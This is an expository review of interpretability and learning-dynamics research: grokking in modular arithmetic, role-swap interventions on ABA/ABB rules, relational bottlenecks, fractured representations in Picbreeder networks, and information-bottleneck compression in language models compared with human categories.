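They also used the circular code to investigate the sudden jump in accuracy. For about the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the five frequencies. The code then formed gradually until about epoch 9,400. During this phase, removing the frequencies made the answers to the training sums increasingly worse, although accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy on new sums rose in the last phase, which ended around epoch 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

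Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks all weights. The circular solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one, so weight decay favours it once both give the right answers. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), their networks did not grok. Weight decay thus supplies the penalty on detail that the prediction objective lacks. The amount of data also mattered, since with enough examples, accuracy on the training sums and on new sums improved together.

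The circular code clearly passes two of the tests. It discards irrelevant detail, since the directions that determine the answer encode the sum but not the pair that produced it, and the interventions show that the network uses the code. The code is weak evidence about roles, because 8 + 7 and 7 + 8 have the same answer and a network can ignore which number came first. Subtraction would be a harder test of roles. The new sums also contained only familiar numbers, since the training set included 30 percent of all pairs and each number appeared in each position about 34 times on average.

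Later work has complicated the idea of a single circular algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, simpler networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in the modular system, and changing the training settings could produce a different circuit. The paper proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm covers these variants. If that is right, networks with different circuits can follow the same abstract pattern of computation, and researchers who compare them unit by unit will miss the similarity.

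Multiplication on the clock looked like an exception, because the networks seemed to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of analysis. On a clock with seven numbers, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0, in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, where 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves 5 after a full turn of 7. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, called discrete logarithms. Ordering the numbers by exponent reduces the apparently dense pattern to a few frequencies and reveals that the network is doing addition. A search for structure may therefore fail because the researchers described the activations in the wrong terms.

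*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking, the circular code and the same trigonometric steps in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, when the numbers are pictures. The analysis covers the version of the task in which each number has only one picture, so the network did not have to learn to ignore differences in appearance. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds the circular geometry, or insensitivity to the order of the numbers, into the network and predicts that it will then skip the long memorisation phase. If this prediction holds, it would support the explanation of grokking, but it would not show that networks learn the structure in ordinary training without such help.

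### Patterns in sequences

Unlike a restaurant visit, addition has no events that unfold in order. Boboeva, Pezzotta and colleagues (2025), in *From sequences to schemas*, studied a simple kind of order with patterns such as AAB and ABA. The sequences "aac" and "bba" both follow AAB, because their first two letters match and the third differs. The letters are the fillers, and the positions that hold the same letter define the pattern.

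They generated six-letter sequences from a branching tree, in which each step leads to one of two letters, and trained recurrent neural networks to identify each sequence's pattern. A recurrent network processes one item at a time and feeds its activations back into itself, so its state depends on all the letters so far. The trained network could classify sequences that were not in its training data. Its final states clustered by pattern, and individual units responded much more to the pattern than to particular letters. Removing the units that responded most to one pattern mainly impaired the network's ability to classify that pattern.

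A preprint from April 2026 by the same group, again called *From sequences to schemas*, looks at the connections behind these clusters. One can write the table W of recurrent weights as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads the network's activity along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u, with strength σ. The connectivity is low-rank if a few parts account for nearly all of its effect. In the trained networks, the strongest part accumulated information about whether each letter was the same as the one before. The network's states therefore spread out like a tree, with "same" and "different" leading to separate branches, although the training labels contained no information about individual steps.

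The group then removed this strongest part. The networks lost their memory of earlier steps but could still detect whether the latest letter had changed. After "aab", for example, such a network would detect the change from a to b but not that the first two letters matched. This selective damage is better evidence than a general fall in accuracy because it links one component to one relation that the researchers put into the data.

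The networks therefore do well on the tests for discarding detail and for causation, and they encode a relation between positions separately from the letters in them. They only partly pass the test for new fillers, because an unseen sequence can consist entirely of familiar letters. A letter that never occurred in training would be a harder test. Experiments on transformers trained on ABA and ABB rules examine when a network learns the rule and when it learns a shortcut.

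The training task also made a large difference. The classifier's training data labelled which sequences belong together, so it could discard the letters themselves. A network trained to predict the next letter has to retain them, because predicting a repeat requires information about which letter came before. In the 2025 experiments, networks trained on prediction generalised well, but their representations had more dimensions than the classifier's. The 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, reports that networks trained on prediction do not form the abstract representations on their own.

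The two papers differ on whether a predictor can benefit from the classifier's abstraction. In 2025, Boboeva and colleagues found that starting a predictor with the classifier's weights improved generalisation only marginally. The later preprint reports that transferring the low-rank part significantly speeds up learning and improves generalisation, and that training on sequences without the abstract structure does not have the same effect. The preprint's method is more selective, which may explain the difference, but its result needs replication.

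### Clean tasks and natural data

All these tasks have a regular structure. Every sum in clock arithmetic follows the same rule, and the two families match person for person. Natural data has exceptions. In restaurant visits, for example, some customers pay before they eat, and some leave without paying. A network that learns only the general pattern will get these cases wrong, so a network trained on natural data continues to benefit from keeping some of the detail.

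Natural data also contain more clues. Hinton chose an input that gave no direct information about people's features, to make the problem difficult. He noted that in many tasks the useful features are visible. For example, a person's size and hair often indicate their sex. Such clues could help a network find the right categories sooner, or let it answer correctly without learning the relations.

In the made-up tasks, the experimenters also decide what counts as the correct generalisation. Hinton acknowledged that he had no general theory of how a set of examples should be extended, and could show only that the network's answers agreed with the structure people see in the domain. For natural text, people may disagree about that structure, and researchers don't know in advance which description of the activations will reveal it. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal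 of manual work on a network with a single circuit, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks.

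## What decides whether a network learns the rule or a shortcut

On natural data, several solutions often give the same answers. A shortcut is a solution that works on the training data by exploiting surface statistics, such as taking the first name in a sentence to be the payer. That shortcut fails on "Tom got his money from Maria", where Maria is the payer. The solution a network learns could depend on its training data, its architecture, or how the search for weights proceeds. Researchers have varied all of these in networks small enough to examine.

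### Swapping a role inside the network

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch to complete sequences that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB. Each prompt has five tokens. The first three are an example of one rule, and the last two begin a second example of the same rule, which the network has to complete. The right answer after "cup hat cup, pen key" is "pen", because the first example follows ABA, and the right answer after "cup hat hat, pen key" is "key". The real tokens were arbitrary symbols, and in the basic version Li and Webb drew four new ones at random for every prompt, so no single token indicated the rule. The transformers had the same design as GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019.

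In a trained network, three attention heads in an early layer attended from the third token to whichever earlier token matched it. Their output depended on the rule and hardly at all on the tokens. Li and Webb call them symbol abstraction heads, after similar heads in pretrained language models. They then trained linear probes on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. The probes transferred perfectly as detectors of a token's role, A or B, in the first five layers and as detectors of the correct answer in the last five. The network therefore converts roles into an answer about halfway through its layers.

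Li and Webb then measured how far the answer depends on the role. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, which gives a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens, which gives e_B. The tokens cancel out, so the difference between the two vectors reflects only the rule. For a new ABA prompt, they changed the residual stream z at the third token, in every layer, to

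z − e_A + e_B

The prompt is still "cup hat cup, pen key", but a network that relies on an abstract role should now answer "key". The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer changes to the one the opposite rule would give.

A high flip rate is evidence that the network meets two of the tests for a schema. The same vector works for many different tokens, so the network encodes the role separately from its fillers, and changing the role changes the answer. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network may not represent the rule at all, or may encode it in a different direction for each token, which an average would miss.

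### More varied data

The flip rate was near 0 percent with 200 training examples and 100 percent with 100,000 or more. This result is weak evidence about shortcuts, because the networks trained on few examples had only memorised them and failed on new prompts.

Li and Webb therefore also created data in which a shortcut gives the right answer on new prompts too. They varied the share of tokens that occurred in only one role from 0 to 100 percent. At 100 percent, half the tokens occurred only in the A role and the other half only in the B role. If "cup" is always an A token, a network that receives "cup" in third place can copy the fourth token without checking whether "cup" has occurred before. As the share rose, the flip rate fell from 98 percent to near 0, although all the networks answered new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly.

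In a reversed-role test, Li and Webb swapped the two sets of tokens, so that former B tokens filled the A role. In "hat cup hat, key pen", the rule gives "key", but a network that has learned to treat "hat" as a sign of ABB copies the fifth token and answers "pen". Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed the test, while networks with a larger vocabulary passed, even when every token had a fixed role in training.

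Each token appears in a role it never had in training, so the test comes closer to using new fillers than the letter sequences of Boboeva and colleagues did. But a network could still use a shortcut, answering with whichever of the last two tokens belongs to the same set as the third. In the example, "hat" and "key" are both former B tokens, so this shortcut also gives "key". Prompts whose tokens all come from one set would distinguish this shortcut from the rule.

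Vocabulary size mattered even without fixed roles. The flip rate was 0 percent with 50 tokens, 5 percent with 100, and close to 100 percent from 500 tokens upward. The networks with 100 tokens answered new prompts correctly, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the difference. Li and Webb expected this pattern because variety makes shortcuts based on particular tokens work less well. A solution that treats tokens individually grows with the vocabulary, while comparing two tokens is the same operation whether the vocabulary has 50 tokens or 10,000.

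With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate from 5 to 95 percent. But the ten rules were also longer, with five-token patterns such as ABCBA, so the number of rules may not account for the whole increase. The 5 percent is also hard to reconcile with the 98 percent at the start of the fixed-role experiment, which Li and Webb's appendix also plots for a vocabulary of 100. They do not clearly explain why unbiased networks score so differently in the two cases.

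### The rule can arrive late

Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first reached 95 percent accuracy. When they continued training the networks with small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0 percent when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. The delay resembles grokking, except that in grokking accuracy on new examples jumps, while here it was already high. Only the intervention showed that the network had changed its method.

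A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96 percent as soon as its accuracy converged. It took longer than the large network to reach that accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution and so had to learn the rule directly. This fits the argument from information theory that limited capacity favours general codes, although two network sizes are limited evidence for it.

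Nanda and colleagues attributed grokking to weight decay, which Li and Webb did not use. Li and Webb did use dropout, another form of regularisation, which switches off random units during training, but they did not test whether it caused the late change.

### Networks without attention

Transformers seem well suited to rules like ABA because an attention head compares tokens with one another. Each token has a query and a key, which determine how relevant one token is to another, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. Li and Webb removed features of this design one at a time, using a vocabulary of 10,000. In one version, the components that process each position separately had different weights at every position. In another, the query, key and value were the same vector. Both reached a flip rate of 100 percent. A third version, which replaced the comparison of query and key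 with a small trained network, reached about 90 percent on average.

They then tested a network without attention, a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of one layer feeds into every unit of the next. It reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs. Like the transformers, it had a lower flip rate when more tokens had fixed roles, and it failed the reversed-role test only when its vocabulary was small. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. How it represents the rule is still unknown.

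Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a task that requires matching people to attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". They swapped the vector that marks the first pair with the one that marks the second, and counted how often the network gave the other person's attribute. Both transformers and multilayer perceptrons did so 100 percent of the time. When some tokens occurred only as people and the rest only as attributes, the rate fell to 44 percent, a smaller drop than in the ABA task. The drop may be smaller because knowing that "tall" is always an attribute does not help the network determine whose it is.

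### Building the comparison in

Taylor Webb, one of the two authors of this study, had earlier argued for designing networks around relations. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that passes only relations between inputs on to later processing. For inputs x₁ to x_N, the later layers receive

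R = { r(xᵢ, xⱼ) : i ≠ j }

where r is a function that compares two inputs. A common choice is the inner product φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ), which multiplies the matching entries of two encodings and adds up the results, so that similar encodings give a high number.

Suppose r is 1 when two pictures show the same kind of thing and 0 when they show different kinds. For pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, r is 0 for the first and second, 1 for the first and third, and 0 for the second and third. Pictures of a plane, a car and another plane give the same three numbers. The later layers cannot tell the two cases apart, so whatever they learn from the animals also applies to the vehicles. This design removes in advance the details that an ordinary network has to learn to discard.

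One network of this type, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, has a memory with two columns. For each object, one column stores an encoding of the picture and the other stores a vector from a separate control network. When a new object arrives, the memory compares its encoding with the stored ones and returns the control vectors paired with similar encodings. The control network never receives the encodings. In a test with 100 objects, 95 of which were missing from training, only this network did well on the missing objects. Most of the other networks tested, which included transformers and other standard designs, did well when training included all the objects. According to Webb and colleagues, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network can learn such patterns from as few as four examples.

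The inner product cannot distinguish roles, because φ(a) · φ(b) equals φ(b) · φ(a). It can show that a payment connects Maria and Tom, but not who paid. Another design, the Abstractor, encodes the two items differently, as φ(a) · ψ(b), so their order matters. It learned to sort objects by size relations such as greater-than considerably faster than a transformer did.

A strict bottleneck also discards too much for many schemas. In the restaurant schema, we expect the waiter to be a person and the meal to be food, but a network that receives only comparisons has no access to this information. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning mixes relations with content, and they suggest a graded bottleneck that would let some content through.

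Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, tested whether a bottleneck also improves the encodings that feed into it. They trained two networks to judge the similarity between pairs of grey shapes, which varied independently in size and brightness. One, the relational network, gave the distance between its two encodings as its answer, while the other, a standard network, passed the encodings through further layers. The relational network learned faster and generalised sooner to sizes and brightnesses outside the training range. Only the relational network encoded size and brightness along perpendicular directions.

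Campbell and Cohen trained the relational network to reproduce distances in a plane whose axes were size and brightness. If the distances between encodings match those in the plane, the encodings must form a copy of it, including its right angles, so the right angles are less surprising than they look. The experiment shows that the bottleneck carries structure from the training signal back into the encodings, but the signal already contained that structure.

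Their second experiment used six four-sided figures, one of which had a displaced corner. The relational network made more errors on irregular shapes, as people do, while a network trained with a standard method, SimCLR, made errors more like those of baboons. A linear model explained 89 percent of the variation in regularity from the relational network's encodings and 68 percent from the SimCLR network's. But the shape's category was easier to read from the SimCLR network (92 percent accuracy against 86).

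*Few-Shot Learning of Visual Compositional Concepts through Probabilistic Schema Induction* (Lee, Webb and colleagues, 2025) builds far more structure into its model. The model represents each image as a graph whose nodes are objects and whose arrows are relations such as "inside". To form a schema, it matches corresponding objects across several example images, then averages the matched nodes and arrows. A cat inside a box and a dog inside a house would give a schema with one thing inside another. Gick and Holyoak proposed a similar process for people who compare analogous stories, and Holyoak also co-wrote this paper.

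The model classifies a new image by its similarity to each schema:

G = α · G_objects + (1 − α) · G_relations

During learning, the model adjusts α, the weight it gives to what the objects look like. When two classes of image differed in a single relation, the model's accuracy differed from people's by about 5 percentage points. It did best with α fixed at 0, where it used only relations, and no better than chance with α at 1. When α could vary, it averaged 0.44 and the model matched people most closely. No version matched people well on problems about relations between relations, such as whether two small shapes are equally far from a large one.

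Lee and colleagues took the relations from the program that drew the images and added some noise. The model is therefore given the relation "inside" and only has to learn that it matters. The model is a working example of the explicit account of schemas, but it is weak evidence about whether networks learn relations on their own.

### Architecture against data

Li and Webb conclude that variety in the data, not architecture, is the main reason that networks develop such mechanisms. The test in which only a specially designed network could handle new objects seems to conflict with this, but it used only five training objects, while Li and Webb's transformers needed 500 tokens or more to reach a high flip rate quickly. With only five objects, a standard network can treat each one individually. A relational bottleneck prevents this by design, and a large vocabulary makes it impractical. Architecture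 and varied data can therefore partly substitute for each other, and architecture matters most when varied examples are scarce. It still affected learning speed with 10,000 tokens, where the transformer learned in half as many steps as the multilayer perceptron.

Li and Webb also tested only rules that had occurred in training. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) found that architecture affected how well networks handled new rules. They trained four networks on rows of three pictures that each followed one of 35 rules, such as "the shape stays constant", and tested them on five other rules. Given a sample row, the networks had to pick which of two other rows followed the same rule.

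All four networks did better than chance. The Scattering Compositional Learner did best. It applies one shared relational module to every attribute, so what it learns about constant colour can carry over to constant shape. On the trials that people also attempted, its error rate was 26.8 percent and theirs was 27.0 percent, and it tended to have trouble with the same pairs of rules as they did. But a design intended for relations is not enough by itself. A second network with such a design, which compares pairs of pictures and combines the results, generalised less well than a standard vision transformer.

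### The same picture from different networks

The way training searches for weights may matter too. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that give the same outputs but were produced by different kinds of search. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network generated each image by calculating every pixel's colour from its position. Users picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and the site mutated and combined the networks behind them to make the next set. Users had no fixed target and often kept breeding from an image that looked promising without knowing what it would become.

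Kumar and colleagues took networks that generate images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each into an equivalent multilayer perceptron. For each, they then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to produce the same image. The resulting images were almost identical to the originals. Because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, one can draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture and inspect the entire network. In the original skull network, which came from Picbreeder, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, no layer before the output encodes the two sides as symmetric.

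Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity in several unconnected pieces, here the two halves of the skull, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations.

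Their main evidence comes from changing one weight at a time and redrawing the image. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In the apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained copies mostly distorts the image or breaks its symmetry, and a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem.

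Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copies are just as orderly along directions that combine many units by changing weights in random directions and by redrawing the activations along their main axes of variation. The copies remained disorderly, and so did networks that used only ReLU units. However, the evidence is visual and covers only three images. Kumar and colleagues chose which changes to illustrate, although they published the full set, and they did not measure disorder numerically.

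Li and Webb's swap of activations shows what a network uses to produce its present answer, while changing a weight makes a slightly different network and so indicates what the network could easily become with more training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as a case in which two networks are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention. If the difference matters in practice, it should therefore appear when the networks learn something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies this with the Picbreeder networks and their copies, and argues that the unified ones are less likely to lose old abilities during new training.

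Gradient descent may not be the cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which an evolutionary algorithm was given Picbreeder images as fixed targets and produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. They think the order of discovery matters more. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and later networks inherited the symmetry. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) replies that gradient descent does find well-organised solutions to this kind of task, but only for a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. It too considers only multilayer perceptrons.

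The training data could also explain the result. Each copy trained on all 65,536 pixels of a single skull image, so it never had to generalise, and nothing in training favoured a symmetric code over two separate halves. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might eventually unify its representation, but they did not test this. Li and Webb trained their transformers on varied data, using ordinary gradient descent and a fixed objective, and found the opposite of fracture, with a single role vector that worked across tokens.

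For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence, and it could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. These are a handful of trials on models that newer ones have replaced. Such an error might come from two separate counting mechanisms, or from one mechanism that receives poor input in the less familiar case. Kumar and colleagues add that a later model's success does not show that it uses a single mechanism, because more training data could correct the failures without unifying the separate mechanisms.

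Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, study a more systematic version of the problem. Training text often presents one concept in several forms, such as a fact in English and Swahili or a function in Python and Haskell. They report that language models can compartmentalise such material. In Li and Webb's experiments, variety meant more tokens in the same format, which favoured a single rule. When one concept appears in several formats, a network can reduce its training error by learning each format separately.

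## How language models compress, and how their categories compare with human ones

A language model that learns a concept separately in English and in Swahili has compressed its training text less than it could. Conklin and colleagues estimated how much information about a text remains in a large model's activations, to find out how much such models compress. Shani and colleagues compared the groups that words form inside models with the categories people use. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether compression is associated with better performance.

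### Estimating information in a large model

Conklin and colleagues use an estimate called soft entropy because the binning method of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby takes far too much memory in a model with dozens of layers and thousands of units in each. They scale every activation vector to the same length, so that it lies on a sphere, and place 100 reference points on the sphere at random. They split each activation among all the reference points, giving larger shares to those in more similar directions. Averaging these shares over many tokens gives a probability for each reference point, and the entropy of the probabilities measures how widely the activations spread. Conklin and colleagues divide the entropy by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1, and average it over the layers.

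The information that the activations carry about the input is then

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z|X=x)

where H(Z) is the spread of all activations and H(Z|X=x) is the spread of those with input x. Suppose there are only four reference points, and the activations as a whole spread evenly over them, so H(Z) is 1. If the activations at the word "waiter" spread evenly over just two of the points, their entropy is 0.5, or one bit out of a possible two. If the same holds for every other word, I(X;Z) is 0.5. It falls to 0 if the activations for each word spread evenly over all four points, because their direction no longer helps to identify the word.

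The formula needs many activations with the same input, but a language model's input is all the text so far, and most long texts occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore replace that text with its last one to four tokens. With one token, they group all activations at "waiter", and with two, only those where "waiter" follows "the". They also shorten the text that follows to estimate I(Z;Y), the information about what comes next. Four-token sequences are so rare in their sample of 10,000 web passages that the estimates based on them are noisy.

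Soft entropy is a smoother version of binning, so a fall in I(X;Z) again means that activations for different inputs overlap more in direction, not necessarily that the network has erased anything. Conklin and colleagues use the values only for comparisons on the same data. Halving the number of reference points changed the values but not the overall pattern.

### Expansion and compression during training

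OLMo2 is a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, information about both the input and the following text rose at first. As the prediction error began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one stayed roughly the same. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path. This is the order Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted, in networks far larger than those in the original dispute.

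The match is weaker for longer sequences. With three or four tokens, the information about the following text fell as well. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because the text before and after a given point is so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other. That may be right, but the bottleneck is supposed to remove what does not help prediction, and here the model seems to lose some predictive information too.

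The model with 1 billion parameters completed the expansion but then failed to compress. Its position fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the theoretical bound. More of its information was about single tokens, and less about their context, than in the larger models. Li and Webb found roughly the opposite pattern, with their small transformer learning the abstract rule sooner than their large one. But web text is much more varied than ABA sequences, so a small model may have to use most of its capacity for individual words.

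Size alone doesn't explain the difference. In Pythia, another family with public checkpoints, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed in the later part of training while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model. Conklin and colleagues think the size a model needs depends on how much data it has to compress, and that the larger Pythia model had not trained long enough.

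Their claim that models approach "optimal" compression depends on how they draw the bound. The true bottleneck curve gives the most information about Y that any representation can have for a given amount about X. Calculating it means finding the best possible encoder of natural language, and their procedure stopped converging for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens. They use the straight line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) instead, and define optimality as

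I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z)

which equals 1 on the line. The line rests on the fact that a representation computed from X cannot contain more information about Y than about X. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally looser than the true curve, so a model could compress as well as possible and still score below 1.

In the single-token version, the line is also not a strict limit, because an activation at "waiter" depends on the whole story so far and can help predict the next word in ways that "waiter" alone cannot. A high ratio doesn't mean that a representation is rich, since even a nearly empty code can lie close to the line. On the normalised scale, no open model settled above 0.15 for information about the current token, while the bound allowed about 0.7 for the largest vocabulary for which it could be calculated. The measurements support the more modest conclusion that larger models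 come to keep less input information for each unit of predictive information.

### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. They used rank correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Models with more information about the current token tended to do worse (r = −0.38), while information about the next token was not significantly correlated with performance (r = 0.08). Optimality, the ratio of the two, correlated with the average score at r = 0.52. Models in which context made up a larger share of the information also tended to do better.

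The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with preference information. Conklin and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same prompt and measured how well the activations distinguished the answers raters preferred from those they rejected. Raters often prefer the more correct answer, as the researchers note, so this measure overlaps with what the benchmarks test. Instruction following was an exception, in that preference information predicted it (r = 0.39) but optimality did not (r = 0.07).

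None of this shows that compression causes good performance. The 47 models come from six families whose members share much of their design and training data, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases. Better data or longer training could raise both the benchmark scores and the ratio. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that account for the number of parameters, but these do not rule out differences in data as an explanation. A causal test would change how much a model compresses, keep the rest of its training the same, and measure whether the scores change. Conklin and colleagues propose using optimality to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but they have not yet tested either use.

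### Birds, furniture and clothing

A model could compress a great deal and still group things in ways that no person would. To compare models with people, Shani and colleagues digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people had rated how well items fit a category. The data contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and clothing. They extracted vectors for the items' names from more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Some vectors were static embeddings, which are fixed and come from a model's input table. Others were activations from later layers as the model processed the word in a sentence such as "This is a robin."

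They grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of compact clusters, and set that number to match the human categories. They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. AMI averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Models therefore recover a good part of the human categories, even though the clustering did not use the category names.

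Larger models did not always score higher in English. BERT-large, a network with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of each position, while most current language models are decoders, which use only the words before it. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single vector, came close to the best layers of recent models. The categories seem easy to extract from the contexts in which words occur, so finding them in a network is weak evidence of a sophisticated schema.

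The exact level of agreement is uncertain. An appendix table lists AMI scores for static embeddings that are all below 0.3, and Shani and colleagues don't reconcile them with the average of 0.45. The same table gives negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative, so some of its columns may be mislabelled. The best-layer figures are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same score to choose the layer and to report the result.

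They also followed OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of the OLMo2 models, through 57 checkpoints. Agreement with human categories rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 training steps and then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23. Shani and colleagues interpret the later phase as a reorganisation towards more efficient codes. Its timing resembles that of the compression Conklin and colleagues found, but a change in which layer agrees best with human categories does not by itself show that the model has discarded anything.

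### Typicality

People judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others, which psychologists call typicality. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In a schema, a typical member serves as the default, so someone who hears only that a bird landed on the table is more likely to imagine a robin than a penguin.

Shani and colleagues used cosine similarity to test whether "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does, and compared the results with the human typicality ratings. For static embeddings, most decoders had rank correlations below 0.15. BERT-large reached 0.38 on the smallest dataset and about 0.25 on the others. Word2Vec and GloVe did better than nearly all the language models, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.44. The language models' correlations were generally weaker in the layers that best separated the categories than in their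 static embeddings.

Shani and colleagues' test does not fully support their conclusion that the models miss the internal structure of human categories, because the cosine between two words is a doubtful measure of typicality. People judged how good an example of a bird a robin is, whereas the cosine between "robin" and "bird" depends on everything the two vectors encode, including how common the words are and what kinds of sentence they appear in. "Bird" might even occur more often near "ostrich" than near "robin", because writers are more likely to have to explain what an ostrich is. A decoder's static embeddings are also only the input to its first layer, and its training objective does not require an item to lie close to the name of its category.

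The paper is also unclear about which similarity it measured. The main text describes similarity to the category name, while the captions of the result tables describe similarity to the centre of the category's cluster. Either way, a low correlation shows only that the distance used doesn't encode typicality. A model could still encode it along another direction, which a linear probe trained on some categories and tested on others might find. Researchers could also ask the model to rate the items, as the psychologists asked people.

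### Do models compress better than people?

The most striking claim that Shani and colleagues make is that models balance compression and meaning more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β · D

and lower scores are better. I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. The distortion D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. They set β to 1. The groups that k-means found had lower scores than the human categories for every number of groups they tried.

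A made-up example with four animals shows why this comparison may be unfair. Suppose a model places them along a line, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the whale at 5. People group the robin with the penguin as birds and the bat with the whale as mammals. These groups have centres at 2 and 3, so every animal is 2 away from its centre and D is 4. K-means would group the two flying animals together and the two swimming ones together. Each animal is 0.5 from its centre, so D is 0.25. Both groupings have two groups of two, so I(X;C) is 1 bit for each. L is 5 for the human categories and 1.25 for the k-means groups.

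K-means gets the lower score because it chooses its groups to minimise D in that space, whereas the human categories were not chosen that way. If people perceive a robin and a penguin as close together, as they might, grouping the two would have low distortion in a space based on human judgements. Judging whether models are more efficient therefore requires knowing which space Shani and colleagues used to score the human categories.

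The researchers don't say which space they used to score human categories. Their formula defines distortion with the models' vectors, and they describe no separate space for people, whose data consist of category memberships and ratings. They probably scored human categories in the models' own spaces. However, a figure shows the human score as a single line, when each model's space should give a different score. Unless they used an unmentioned independent space, the lower scores mostly reflect how k-means works and are weak evidence about human thought.

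With β fixed at 1, the formula as stated also makes the score depend on the length of a model's vectors. D is a squared distance, so doubling the length of every vector would quadruple D and worsen the score, without changing which words are close together.

### Colour words

Research on colour naming avoids the problem by measuring human categories in a space based on human perception. Languages differ in how many basic colour words they have and where they put the boundaries between them. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) treat naming as communication in which a speaker has a colour in mind and a listener has to reconstruct it from one word. They represent the speaker's idea of the colour as a blurred region of CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate perceived differences.

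Complexity is the information the word carries about the speaker's idea, and accuracy is the information it gives the listener about the colour. A language with a single colour word would have zero complexity and zero accuracy, while one with a separate word for every shade would have high values of both. The information bottleneck gives a curve showing the best possible accuracy at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages come close to this curve, using data mainly from the World Color Survey, which covers 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. A later reimplementation, *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, replicated the result and found that natural languages cluster towards the low-complexity end of the curve.

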